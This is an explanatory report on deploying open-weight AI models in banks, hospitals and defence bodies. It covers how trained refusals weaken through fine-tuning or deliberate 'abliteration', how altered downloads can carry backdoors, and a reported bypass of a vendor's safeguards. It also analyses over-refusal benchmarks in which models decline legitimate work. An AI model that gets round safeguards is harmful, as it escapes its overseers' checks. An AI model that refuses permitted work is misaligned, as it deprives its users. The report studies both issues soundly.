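# Running open-weight AI models with weakened or removed safeguards in regulated organisations

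## Open weights, safeguards and regulated organisations

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Banks, hospitals, defence bodies and public agencies can run such models on their own machines, which appeals to them when the records they handle may not leave the premises. No vendor can withdraw their copy, but it comes without the filters, account checks and misuse monitoring that a vendor runs around its own service. The file does include one protection, a trained tendency to decline certain requests, though this can weaken by accident and anyone who has the file can remove it.

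Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more open-weight models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey reported in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (Cybernews). In the same article, the European neobank Revolut claims it cut coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. Quality is also less of an obstacle than it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

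### What the file contains

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula that takes in text and computes what text should follow. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that formula. Training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs, and they end up holding what the model has learned. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits each, so the model takes up 60.8 GiB and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller version runs in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Kimi K3, a frontier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving the largest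 open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge letters, and a bank might use customer complaints. Developers also use later rounds of training to teach models to refuse requests on grounds of safety or policy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse across a wide range of content, including illicit advice. The same billions of weights produce both refusals and discharge letters, so training that changes one can also change the other.

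Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release usually supplies the parameters and little else. Its licence may also impose conditions, as Meta's does for its Llama models. The missing data matters more to an auditor than the label, because she can test how the model answers but cannot check what it was trained on.

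### Where the model runs

The most familiar arrangement is to use a closed model through the vendor's interface. The model runs on the vendor's servers, and the organisation reaches it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets the organisation's own software send requests and receive answers. Some vendors let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the weights stay with the vendor.

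In managed hosting, a cloud company runs an open-weight model and sells access to it. Microsoft, for instance, has announced pay-as-you-go access to Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models and a way for customers to bring weights they trained or fine-tuned elsewhere. The customer sends requests over a network, much as it would with a closed vendor, but the company that made the model may not be involved.

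A self-hosted deployment runs on infrastructure that the organisation controls. This can be a rack in its own data centre or, in a looser sense, servers rented through its own cloud account. The most isolated form is a machine with no network connection, which suits classified work and some industrial sites.

In a "sovereign deployment", no foreign company or government can read the data or switch the model off. A model that a domestic firm hosts for the organisation can qualify, while a self-hosted model may not if it runs on servers rented from a foreign cloud company.

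### Three layers of protection

Built-in safeguards are behaviours trained into a model's weights, mainly refusals. Provider-side safeguards are the controls a vendor runs around its hosted model. For example, OpenAI adds classifiers that check inputs and outputs to models already trained to respond safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Provider-side safeguards also include identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse and the power to close an account. The vendor can also repair a hosted model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found an update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which has over three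 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw in the same way.

Deployer-side controls are the access limits, filters, logs and human review that the organisation running the model supplies.

A fraud analyst at a bank might ask a model to write an email that imitates the bank's security team and persuades the reader to enter a password. She would use it for staff training, but a thief could type the same request.

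When she uses a vendor's interface, her request passes through the bank's own login and logging, if the bank has built any, and then the vendor's input filter. The model may refuse the request, and if it complies, a second filter may block the answer. The vendor can also link the request to an account, and may act if that account generates hundreds of such emails. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, including in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

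When a bank sends a request to an open-weight model on a managed host, the model's developer sees none of it. The host may run filters and enforce terms of use, or it may provide only computing power. The bank has to find out which from the contract.

When the model runs on the bank's own servers, nobody outside the bank sees the request. The model's trained refusal, if it is still intact, is the only protection the bank doesn't have to supply itself. If the model complies, the analyst gets the email unless the bank has added a control that blocks it. One option is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a judgement with its reasoning; the deployer decides how to act on it. A bank could write a policy that allows simulated phishing and pair it with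 a rule that only the fraud team may request it.

Disconnecting the system from the network does not change how the model behaves. The guard model has to run inside the isolated system because the system cannot reach an outside service. Isolation keeps outsiders from using the model and prevents the email from being sent over the network, but someone could still copy the text onto paper.

| Arrangement | Built-in safeguards | Provider-side safeguards | Deployer-side controls |
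|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's interface | Present | Present | Whatever the organisation adds in front |
| Managed hosting of an open-weight model | Present if the weights are unaltered | Depends on the host and the contract | Whatever the organisation adds in front |
| Self-hosted, with a network | Present if the weights are unaltered | Absent | Whatever the organisation builds |
| Self-hosted, no network | Present if the weights are unaltered | Absent | Isolation, plus whatever runs locally |

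If the model's refusals were removed, the vendor's filters and account monitoring would still apply when the bank used the model through the vendor's interface. If the bank ran the model on its own server, the only remaining safeguards would be any controls the bank had built itself.

There is a fairly good argument for keeping the model's refusals, because they apply to every request without anyone having to configure them, including requests from the engineer who administers the filters. But the model refuses based on the wording of a request, so it can't reliably tell an analyst from a thief, whereas a bank's login records can at least show who asked. For a legitimate but sensitive task, the bank's own controls may work better, provided they exist.

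Much of the research on open weights is more pessimistic about external safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes content filters and other external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable, and Casper and colleagues agree. Both assessments concern someone who has downloaded the weights and intends harm. In a bank, a few engineers have access to the weights and everyone else uses the model through a text box, so a filter that a malicious downloader could easily disable can still be effective with ordinary staff. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* allows for this, rating such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that companies can build into products.

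### Four ways safeguards go missing

Organisations most often lose safeguards simply by downloading a model, without tampering with it. Provider-side safeguards are services that the provider runs, so they are not included in the download. OpenAI warns enterprises in the gpt-oss model card that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections of its hosted products. Microsoft and Nvidia give a similar warning in a joint paper, noting that developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports. Some developers do publish a content filter alongside the weights, but it only works if the organisation installs it and keeps it running, which makes it a deployer-side control.

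Safeguards can also weaken through benign fine-tuning, which is harder to notice. An organisation trains the model further on harmless data, such as medical questions, and the model's refusals weaken as a side effect. Tse and colleagues list this among accident risks because it needs no bad intent and commonly used datasets can cause it. Merging two models, or compressing one to fit smaller hardware, can also weaken refusals without reducing performance on the task. A team that checks only task performance will therefore miss the change.

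Safeguards can also be removed deliberately. This is usually called "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", and it leaves a model answering requests it would once have declined. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the search phrase "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Some uses are legitimate. For example, a security team may need to analyse an attack that a more cautious model will not discuss. In a regulated organisation, it can be hard to establish who approved such a model, because one engineer can swap a file without telling the compliance department.

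Finally, an organisation may unknowingly download an altered copy of a model. Someone may have modified or repackaged it before it reached the download page, removing its refusals or adding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The file may still have the original model's name. The organisation can guard against this by checking the file's provenance, the verifiable record of who made it and who has changed it. Testing the model's behaviour is a poor substitute for this check.

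The last three cases can all produce a reduced-refusal model, meaning an open-weight model whose trained refusals have been weakened or removed. The remedy depends on the cause. A hospital that fine-tunes its model needs to test it again afterwards. If the hospital is worried about a rogue engineer, it needs a rule about who may replace the model file. If it is worried about the download, it needs to verify the file before anyone loads it.

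### What makes an organisation regulated

A bank holds a licence, and a supervisor can inspect its systems, order changes and, as a last resort, revoke its licence. A hospital usually has a licence too, and owes each patient a duty of care that a court can enforce. A benefits agency may have no licence, but its decisions are bound by statute and can be reviewed by auditors and judges. Defence bodies answer to a ministry and to the law on the use of force. In each case, someone outside the organisation can demand that it explain what it did. The people affected, such as borrowers and patients, have no say in which software it uses.

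These duties apply to the activity, so the organisation is answerable even for a model it did not make. If a bank wrongly turns down a loan, it generally owes the customer the same duty whether the mistake began with a clerk, a spreadsheet or a downloaded model, although the source affects how the bank should fix it. Cybernews reports a similar view on security from Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, who says the business that deploys the system has to make sure it is secure, whether the model is open or closed.

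A hosted vendor's contract may include an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. Organisations that host an open-weight model themselves may have no such promise for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. An open-weight model may also have passed through several modifiers in several countries before it reached the organisation, and Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains make accountability difficult to trace.

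### Inspectability and control

Inspectability and control can easily exist without each other, although advocates of open weights tend to present them as a single benefit. Inspectability is the ability to examine a model's parameters and internal states as well as its outputs. Control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is the ability to influence how a system behaves, including by adjusting or halting it.

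A bank that reaches a closed model through its own gateway decides who may ask what, keeps the logs, and can cut the connection in a minute, but it cannot inspect the model's parameters. It also does not control the model's version. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece in favour of open weights, points out that a vendor's update can change the format, tone or quality of the answers and force a customer to repeat its tests. A downloaded model stays the same until the organisation replaces it.

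A hospital may use an open-weight model through a managed host while its researchers study the same published weights in a laboratory. The researchers can examine every parameter in their copy, but they cannot use it to prove that the host is running the identical file on patients' records. Even a hospital that hosts the model itself may have no record of what its staff use it for.

Access to a model's weights also gives an organisation only limited insight into how the model works. Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that weights are only the product of training, and that publishing them does not make a model transparent in the way that source code makes a program transparent. Techniques for interpreting weights exist, but according to Bengio and colleagues, production systems have made little use of them so far. A hospital with access to all 116.8 billion parameters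 of gpt-oss-120b may still be unable to explain why the model put the wrong dose in a patient's summary.

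## Choosing between a vendor's service and a self-hosted model

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can pay a vendor for each request, or it can buy machines and run an open-weight model itself. People who favour self-hosting mostly argue that it keeps records inside the building and frees the hospital from a supplier's decisions. Opponents argue that self-hosted models are weaker and that the hospital would have to take on all the work a vendor does. Both sides cite cost, but at an ordinary hospital's volumes the vendor is much cheaper.

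### Keeping data inside

A vendor often keeps a copy of each request for a period that can vary by model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A bank that had promised its clients immediate deletion would have had to break that promise or stay on an older model.

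Foreign law is a second concern. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. If an American company runs the model for a French hospital, the authorities can therefore obtain the hospital's requests even from a data centre in Frankfurt. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, there is no such company to serve with an order.

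This argument is much weaker if the hospital already keeps its email and patient records with an American cloud company, as many do, because moving only the model in-house leaves those records where they are. Keeping data in-house also doesn't by itself make it secure. Cooley calls the ability to do so a principal advantage of open weights, but warns that the organisation also becomes responsible for securing the system, including controlling access and fixing vulnerabilities. A large vendor probably does this better than a small hospital. Confidentiality is therefore a nearly decisive reason to self-host when a law or a security classification forbids the data from leaving, but a fairly modest one otherwise.

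### A version that stays the same

A downloaded model stays the same until the bank replaces it. If the bank also keeps the same software and settings, it can rerun a decision from March in November, which is useful when an auditor asks how the bank reached that decision.

A vendor can change its service without the customer asking, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. After Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect and block the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A bank that tested Fable 5 on its own code in June would have found a different model answering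 some of the same requests in July.

Vendors let customers stay on a dated version of a model for some time, which helps. Doing so would not have prevented this problem, though, because Anthropic changed a filter around the model.

A frozen model also keeps its flaws. Anthropic had its fix ready in under three weeks and says it is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of new bypasses. A self-hosting bank has to notice such a report, work out whether it applies to its own model, and build the fix itself. The value of stability therefore depends on the task. A model that never changes is probably ideal for sorting complaints into categories. But if it reads email from strangers, some of whom will try to manipulate it, it gets more dangerous as people find its weaknesses.

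### When supply stops

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including American customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

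The interruption lasted about 18 days. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the same figure, but SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) gives 15 days, which doesn't fit Anthropic's dates. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore it on those platforms as quickly as possible. Many regulated organisations buy software this way.

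The order probably did little harm to cautious customers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, so few banks could have built anything important on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. Still, SecureWorld presents the episode as a demonstration of what dependence on a vendor looks like, and the lack of any notice is alarming. The same order would have been much worse if the model had been in a bank's fraud system for a year.

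Using a second vendor as a backup, the usual precaution, may not help much here, because two American vendors can fail for the same reason on the same day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Customers may also have to do more checks themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users.

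The other well-known case began as a commercial dispute. In August 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date, and would supply no new models before then. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was cancelling because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, given how Elon Musk's companies had treated earlier contracts.

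The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and opens OpenAI's Astra models to more developers and businesses. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind.

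Even if OpenAI had gone ahead, the damage would have been limited. Customers had 76 days' notice, and, as IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out, developers with their own OpenAI accounts could have kept using supported models inside the tool. But a bank should worry that its programmers were exposed to a contract it had not signed, with a clause that another company's acquisition triggered.

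Both documented interruptions ended well for customers, one after 18 days and the other before it took effect. They support having a fallback but only weakly support moving everything in-house.

Self-hosting also offers less protection than its advocates suggest, because a government can forbid a bank to use Kimi K3 even though no outsider can delete the bank's copy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accuses of stealing American AI research. SecureWorld adds that the US Treasury Secretary has raised the possibility of putting such firms on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House accuses Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of another model, Fable 5. Several researchers dispute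 that distillation could explain the model's abilities. A bank can't settle that dispute, but it may have to switch the model off if sanctions follow. Cooley therefore advises companies to check whether a developer is on such lists before they deploy its model, and to plan for changes in the rules or the model's licence.

Downloading a model's weights does not entitle the bank to the next version. If the developer stops publishing weights, the bank will still have its current model, but that model will become outdated.

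### What the vendor's service includes

A vendor can see patterns across all its customers. According to SecureWorld, Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using an estimated 24,000 fake accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. No single customer could have spotted that. A bank that self-hosts sees only its own traffic, so it loses any warning from attacks on other organisations.

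Vendors build their monitoring to catch misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons research. A bank has more reason to fear a clerk who asks the model to summarise her ex-husband's account, which looks like ordinary work to the vendor. The bank can catch her because it knows which accounts she is supposed to open. Vendor monitoring also depends on the vendor keeping data long enough to study it, which was the purpose of the 30-day rule for Fable 5. A customer who insists that the vendor keep nothing also gives up some of the monitoring. The organisation can build replacements for much of what it loses, but it has to pay for them.

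An organisation that self-hosts also loses the protection of a vendor's contract. Cooley notes that a hosted vendor's data-processing terms can help a customer meet its duties on privacy and breach notification. The contract may also include an indemnity, but indemnities usually have caps and exclusions and pay out after the damage, so they are worth less to a hospital that has injured a patient than to a publisher facing a copyright claim. A self-hosting organisation is still bound by the open-weight model's licence, which can limit commercial use or volume. Some licences also forbid using the model's outputs to develop a competing model, so a bank that plans to train a small model on a larger one's answers needs to read that clause first.

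Self-hosting also requires staff to install the software that runs the model, patch it, monitor its performance and respond to failures at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays. Most organisations would spread this work over an existing IT rota, but the rota needs people who understand these systems. A hospital with only one such engineer depends on her instead of on a vendor.

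Managed hosting avoids some of these costs. Cooley says the host may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls, but the customer then has another vendor to manage and its data again leaves the organisation. Unlike with a closed service, the customer can change hosts and keep its model, because several companies can host the same published weights. It would still need to rerun its tests, because hosts may use different settings or compress the model differently.

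### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026). The UK AI Security Institute gives four to seven months for cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

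Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, after Epoch AI's estimate. CBS News reports that, according to Moonshot, the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Although this is a developer's claim about its own product, the lag plausibly differs for each kind of work, and a hospital should care only about the lag on its own work.

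The four-month gap is between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. A gap that short is often trivial for a task like drafting letters, but most organisations can't run the best open-weight model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at the precision OpenAI uses for most of gpt-oss-120b. They would fill nineteen 80 GB processors, with almost no room left for the text the model is working on. A hospital with one such processor can run gpt-oss-120b, which dates from August 2025, so the hospital's lag is well over four months.

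Freezing a model version lengthens the lag. Suppose a bank installs a model that is four months behind and replaces it once a year. Just before each replacement, the model is sixteen months behind, or nineteen if the bank spends three months testing each model before launch. Customers who stay on an old version of a vendor's model also fall behind, but they can usually move to a new one without buying hardware.

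The performance gap between open and closed models may matter less than it appears. Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) claims that systems combining several smaller models have often outperformed larger frontier models in recent evaluations because of how their builders connected them. The foundation supports open weights and doesn't name the evaluations, so the claim deserves some caution. There is stronger evidence that the best closed model may not be for sale. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and its filters on Fable 5 deliberately block some legitimate security work. A bank's security team may be better off with a weaker model if the stronger one's filters block the work it needs to do.

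### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

Much of the public argument for open weights comes from companies that gain from them. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology firms released an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories ask American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers.

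They argue that open weights let customers control their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked into one provider. On safety, they argue that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, while open models let many people find and repair weaknesses. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

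Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which all signed, sell chips. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, notes that open-weight models could increase global adoption of AI and therefore chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Dell sells servers, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten charge customers for running open models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power whichever model runs on it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position on the question.

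Google and OpenAI do not fit that pattern well, because they signed even though they mostly sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his reasons three days after the letter appeared. He agrees with much of it, including the claim that open weights give customers greater control. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says his company has never advocated a ban. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take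 years even in the best case. He is also concerned that developers can hardly guard or monitor published weights and cannot withdraw them.

Instead of a ban, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic also has an obvious interest. It sells access to closed models and is preparing to list its shares, and Axios points out that plentiful open models could squeeze its margins. The Next Web quotes a critic who attributes Anthropic's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy". Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, even though it would protect companies like his from competition. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of wanting a ban, but a less complete defence of his proposed measures on chips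 and distillation. Those measures may be good policy, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The signatories and Amodei agree that open weights give the customer more control, and a bank can use that point without deciding who is right about the rest. They disagree mainly about what criminals and hostile states will do with published models, and a bank's decision to run one barely affects that. Amodei makes a similar point when he says that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Neither side addresses whether a particular bank has the staff and controls to run a model well.

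### A break-even example

The following figures are invented. A bank would spend $40,000 a month on machines, power and support to host a model, however much it used them. A vendor charges $4 per million tokens, the small pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, in which models process language. The break-even volume is the fixed cost divided by the vendor's price:

$40,000 ÷ $4 per million tokens = 10,000 million tokens, or 10 billion tokens a month.

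Self-hosting is cheaper only above that volume. This assumes that each extra token costs the bank nothing. If electricity and wear add a running cost for each million tokens, the bank saves only the difference between the vendor's price and that cost, so the formula becomes fixed cost ÷ (vendor's price − running cost).

Suppose a hospital discharges 5,000 patients a month and uses 5,000 tokens on each discharge letter, counting both the notes the model reads and the letter it writes. That makes 25 million tokens a month, far below the ten billion needed to break even. The vendor would charge $100 for them, while self-hosting would cost $40,000. The hospital may have good reasons to self-host, but it would not save money. A bank with 2,000 programmers would break even if each used 5 million tokens a month, or about 250,000 per working day. Coding tools that repeatedly read through large files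 can plausibly use that much.

The result moves a good deal when the assumptions change. Each row below alters one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Invented assumption | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|
| As above | 10 billion tokens |
| Running cost of $1 per million tokens | 13.3 billion |
| One more engineer, at $15,000 a month | 13.75 billion |
| The vendor halves its price | 20 billion |
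| The alternative is a managed host charging $1 per million tokens | 40 billion |

The last row matters most for claims about savings. A company that replaces an expensive closed model with a self-hosted open-weight one may save a lot, but much of the saving can come from the change of model. The company could often have made that part of the saving by using a managed host, without buying any machines.

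The calculation also assumes that the machines can handle the load. Spread evenly over a 30-day month, 10 billion tokens come to about 3,900 a second. If all the work falls within twenty eight-hour days, the rate is over 17,000 a second. The bank has to buy enough hardware for the busy hours, which then sits idle at night. A spare machine for breakdowns costs extra.

Differences in quality can outweigh all of these costs. At 5,000 tokens a document, 10 billion tokens make 2 million documents. If the self-hosted model gets one more document in a hundred wrong than the vendor's model, and each error takes $2 of a clerk's time to correct, the corrections cost $40,000 a month, as much as the hosting. Errors that nobody corrects may cost more. The calculation also leaves out testing the model before launch, building the filters and logs that a vendor would have supplied, and any loss that an indemnity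 would have covered. It also omits the value of confidentiality and of being able to keep working through a suspension, which are the usual reasons for self-hosting.

### Using both

Few organisations have to choose one arrangement for everything. A bank could run a modest open-weight model on customer records, where the data is sensitive and the work is simple, and send difficult programming to a vendor. Each task then needs its own decision, and staff need to know which system may receive which data, though someone will eventually paste a customer's file into the wrong one.

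The bank could also keep an open-weight model as a fallback for when its vendor fails. A managed host can supply the model at short notice, so the bank doesn't need to own the machines. But it needs to have tested the model on its own work beforehand, with the instructions and filters it would use in production. Anthropic's customers had no warning on 12 June, and a bank that began testing a replacement that evening might well have still been testing when Fable 5 came back.

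## Testing whether refusals block legitimate work

A bank that tries an open-weight model on its own work will probably find that the model refuses some of it. For example, an investigator who has to recognise how criminals split up large deposits to avoid attention might ask the model how they do it, and the model might reply that it can't help with money laundering. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a request that is legitimate for that user and purpose. Arguments for removing a model's refusals usually start from examples like this one. Before the bank decides what to do, it needs to know how much work it is losing, which it can't judge from one example.

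### How to measure over-refusal

Practitioners, such as investigators, should write the test questions, because only they know which dangerous-sounding questions they actually ask in their work. A second practitioner should confirm that each question is legitimate, since the measurement depends on that.

The bank can estimate what share of ordinary work the model refuses by drawing a random sample of requests from its logs. Refusals may be rare, so the sample has to be large. If the true rate is around 2%, the bank needs about 3,000 requests to estimate it to within half a percentage point. The logs will also underrepresent questions that the model always refuses, because staff soon stop asking them. The bank can instead collect legitimate questions that a model is likely to refuse. A few hundred of these will show large differences between models, but the resulting refusal rate applies only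 to questions of that kind.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, take the second approach. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes AI models for military users. Their method sorts each response into one of five groups:

- **Answered:** the model responds to the question.
- **Refused:** it declines for reasons of safety or policy.
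- **Deflected:** it avoids the question by changing the subject or offering only generalities.
- **Lacking information:** it declines because it doesn't know enough.
- **Blank:** nothing comes back, presumably because a filter around the model stopped the response.

The groups need different fixes. Changing a filter may fix a blank response, but a refusal comes from the model itself. A model that lacks information may just need the right document.

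Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another model, called a judge, sort them. When FitzGerald and colleagues relied on a judge alone, it often labelled full answers as refusals, typically because the sensitive content triggered the judge's own safety behaviour and it misunderstood the task. They therefore search each response for phrases such as "I can't" first, and send only the matches to the judge. This fixes the problem but probably creates a smaller one, since an evasive response that contains none of those phrases counts as an answer.

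Three judge models agreed with one another between 98.6% and 99.4% of the time. This suggests that the choice of judge makes little difference, but all three could make the same mistake. A better check is to have people label a few hundred responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two. The EdgeRunner team checked responses by hand while developing the method, but left a formal comparison with human labels to future work.

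A bank using this design should also have practitioners mark the answers for accuracy, because otherwise a confident wrong answer counts as a success. It should include some requests that its staff have no legitimate reason to make, since a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### The EdgeRunner benchmark

US Army veterans wrote the main set of 221 queries without help from AI. The lead writer had spent 20 years in Special Forces. The veterans aimed for realistic, common questions that today's models would be likely to refuse, and covered a range of ranks, tasks and levels of experience. FitzGerald and colleagues then put the queries to 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own.

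The public models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of queries. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the veterans' queries. It omits responses that lacked information because they made up less than 1% for every model.

| Model | Type | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B, reduced-refusal version | Military | 69.5 | 29.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
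| EdgeRunner Medium | Military | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open-weight | 54.3 | 42.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | Open-weight | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | Closed | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
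| EdgeRunner 20B | Military | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 2.9 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5 Nano | Closed | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Open-weight models appear near both the top and the bottom of the table, so an organisation that downloads one to avoid refusals may well get more refusals. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the queries with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on.

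As a cheaper way to produce questions, the company also had three language models write variations on the veterans' queries and kept the best 1,500. Scores on this set and the original have a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but the rates themselves are quite different. Command R+, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, answered 17.5% of the veterans' queries and 69.3% of the variations. Machine-written questions therefore seem good enough for ranking models, but a bank that used them to estimate its own refusal rate could be badly wrong.

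The benchmark has serious limits. Its writers picked queries that models were likely to refuse, so the 97% for gpt-oss-120b is far above the share of a soldier's requests that it would refuse. EdgeRunner also gains from the result, because customers have more reason to buy specialised models if the public ones refuse to help. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system for running military models on local devices as a product. In its favour, the company published a very poor score for its own model.

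Outsiders can't check whether the veterans' queries are common and legitimate, because EdgeRunner has released only a different, machine-written set. The tested models are also ageing. OpenAI, for example, has moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 since the test, and the newer model may refuse at a different rate.

### From a refusal rate to lost work

With only 221 queries, chance has a visible effect on the results. The usual margin of error for DeepSeek R1's answer rate is:

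1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 221) ≈ 0.062, or about 6 percentage points.

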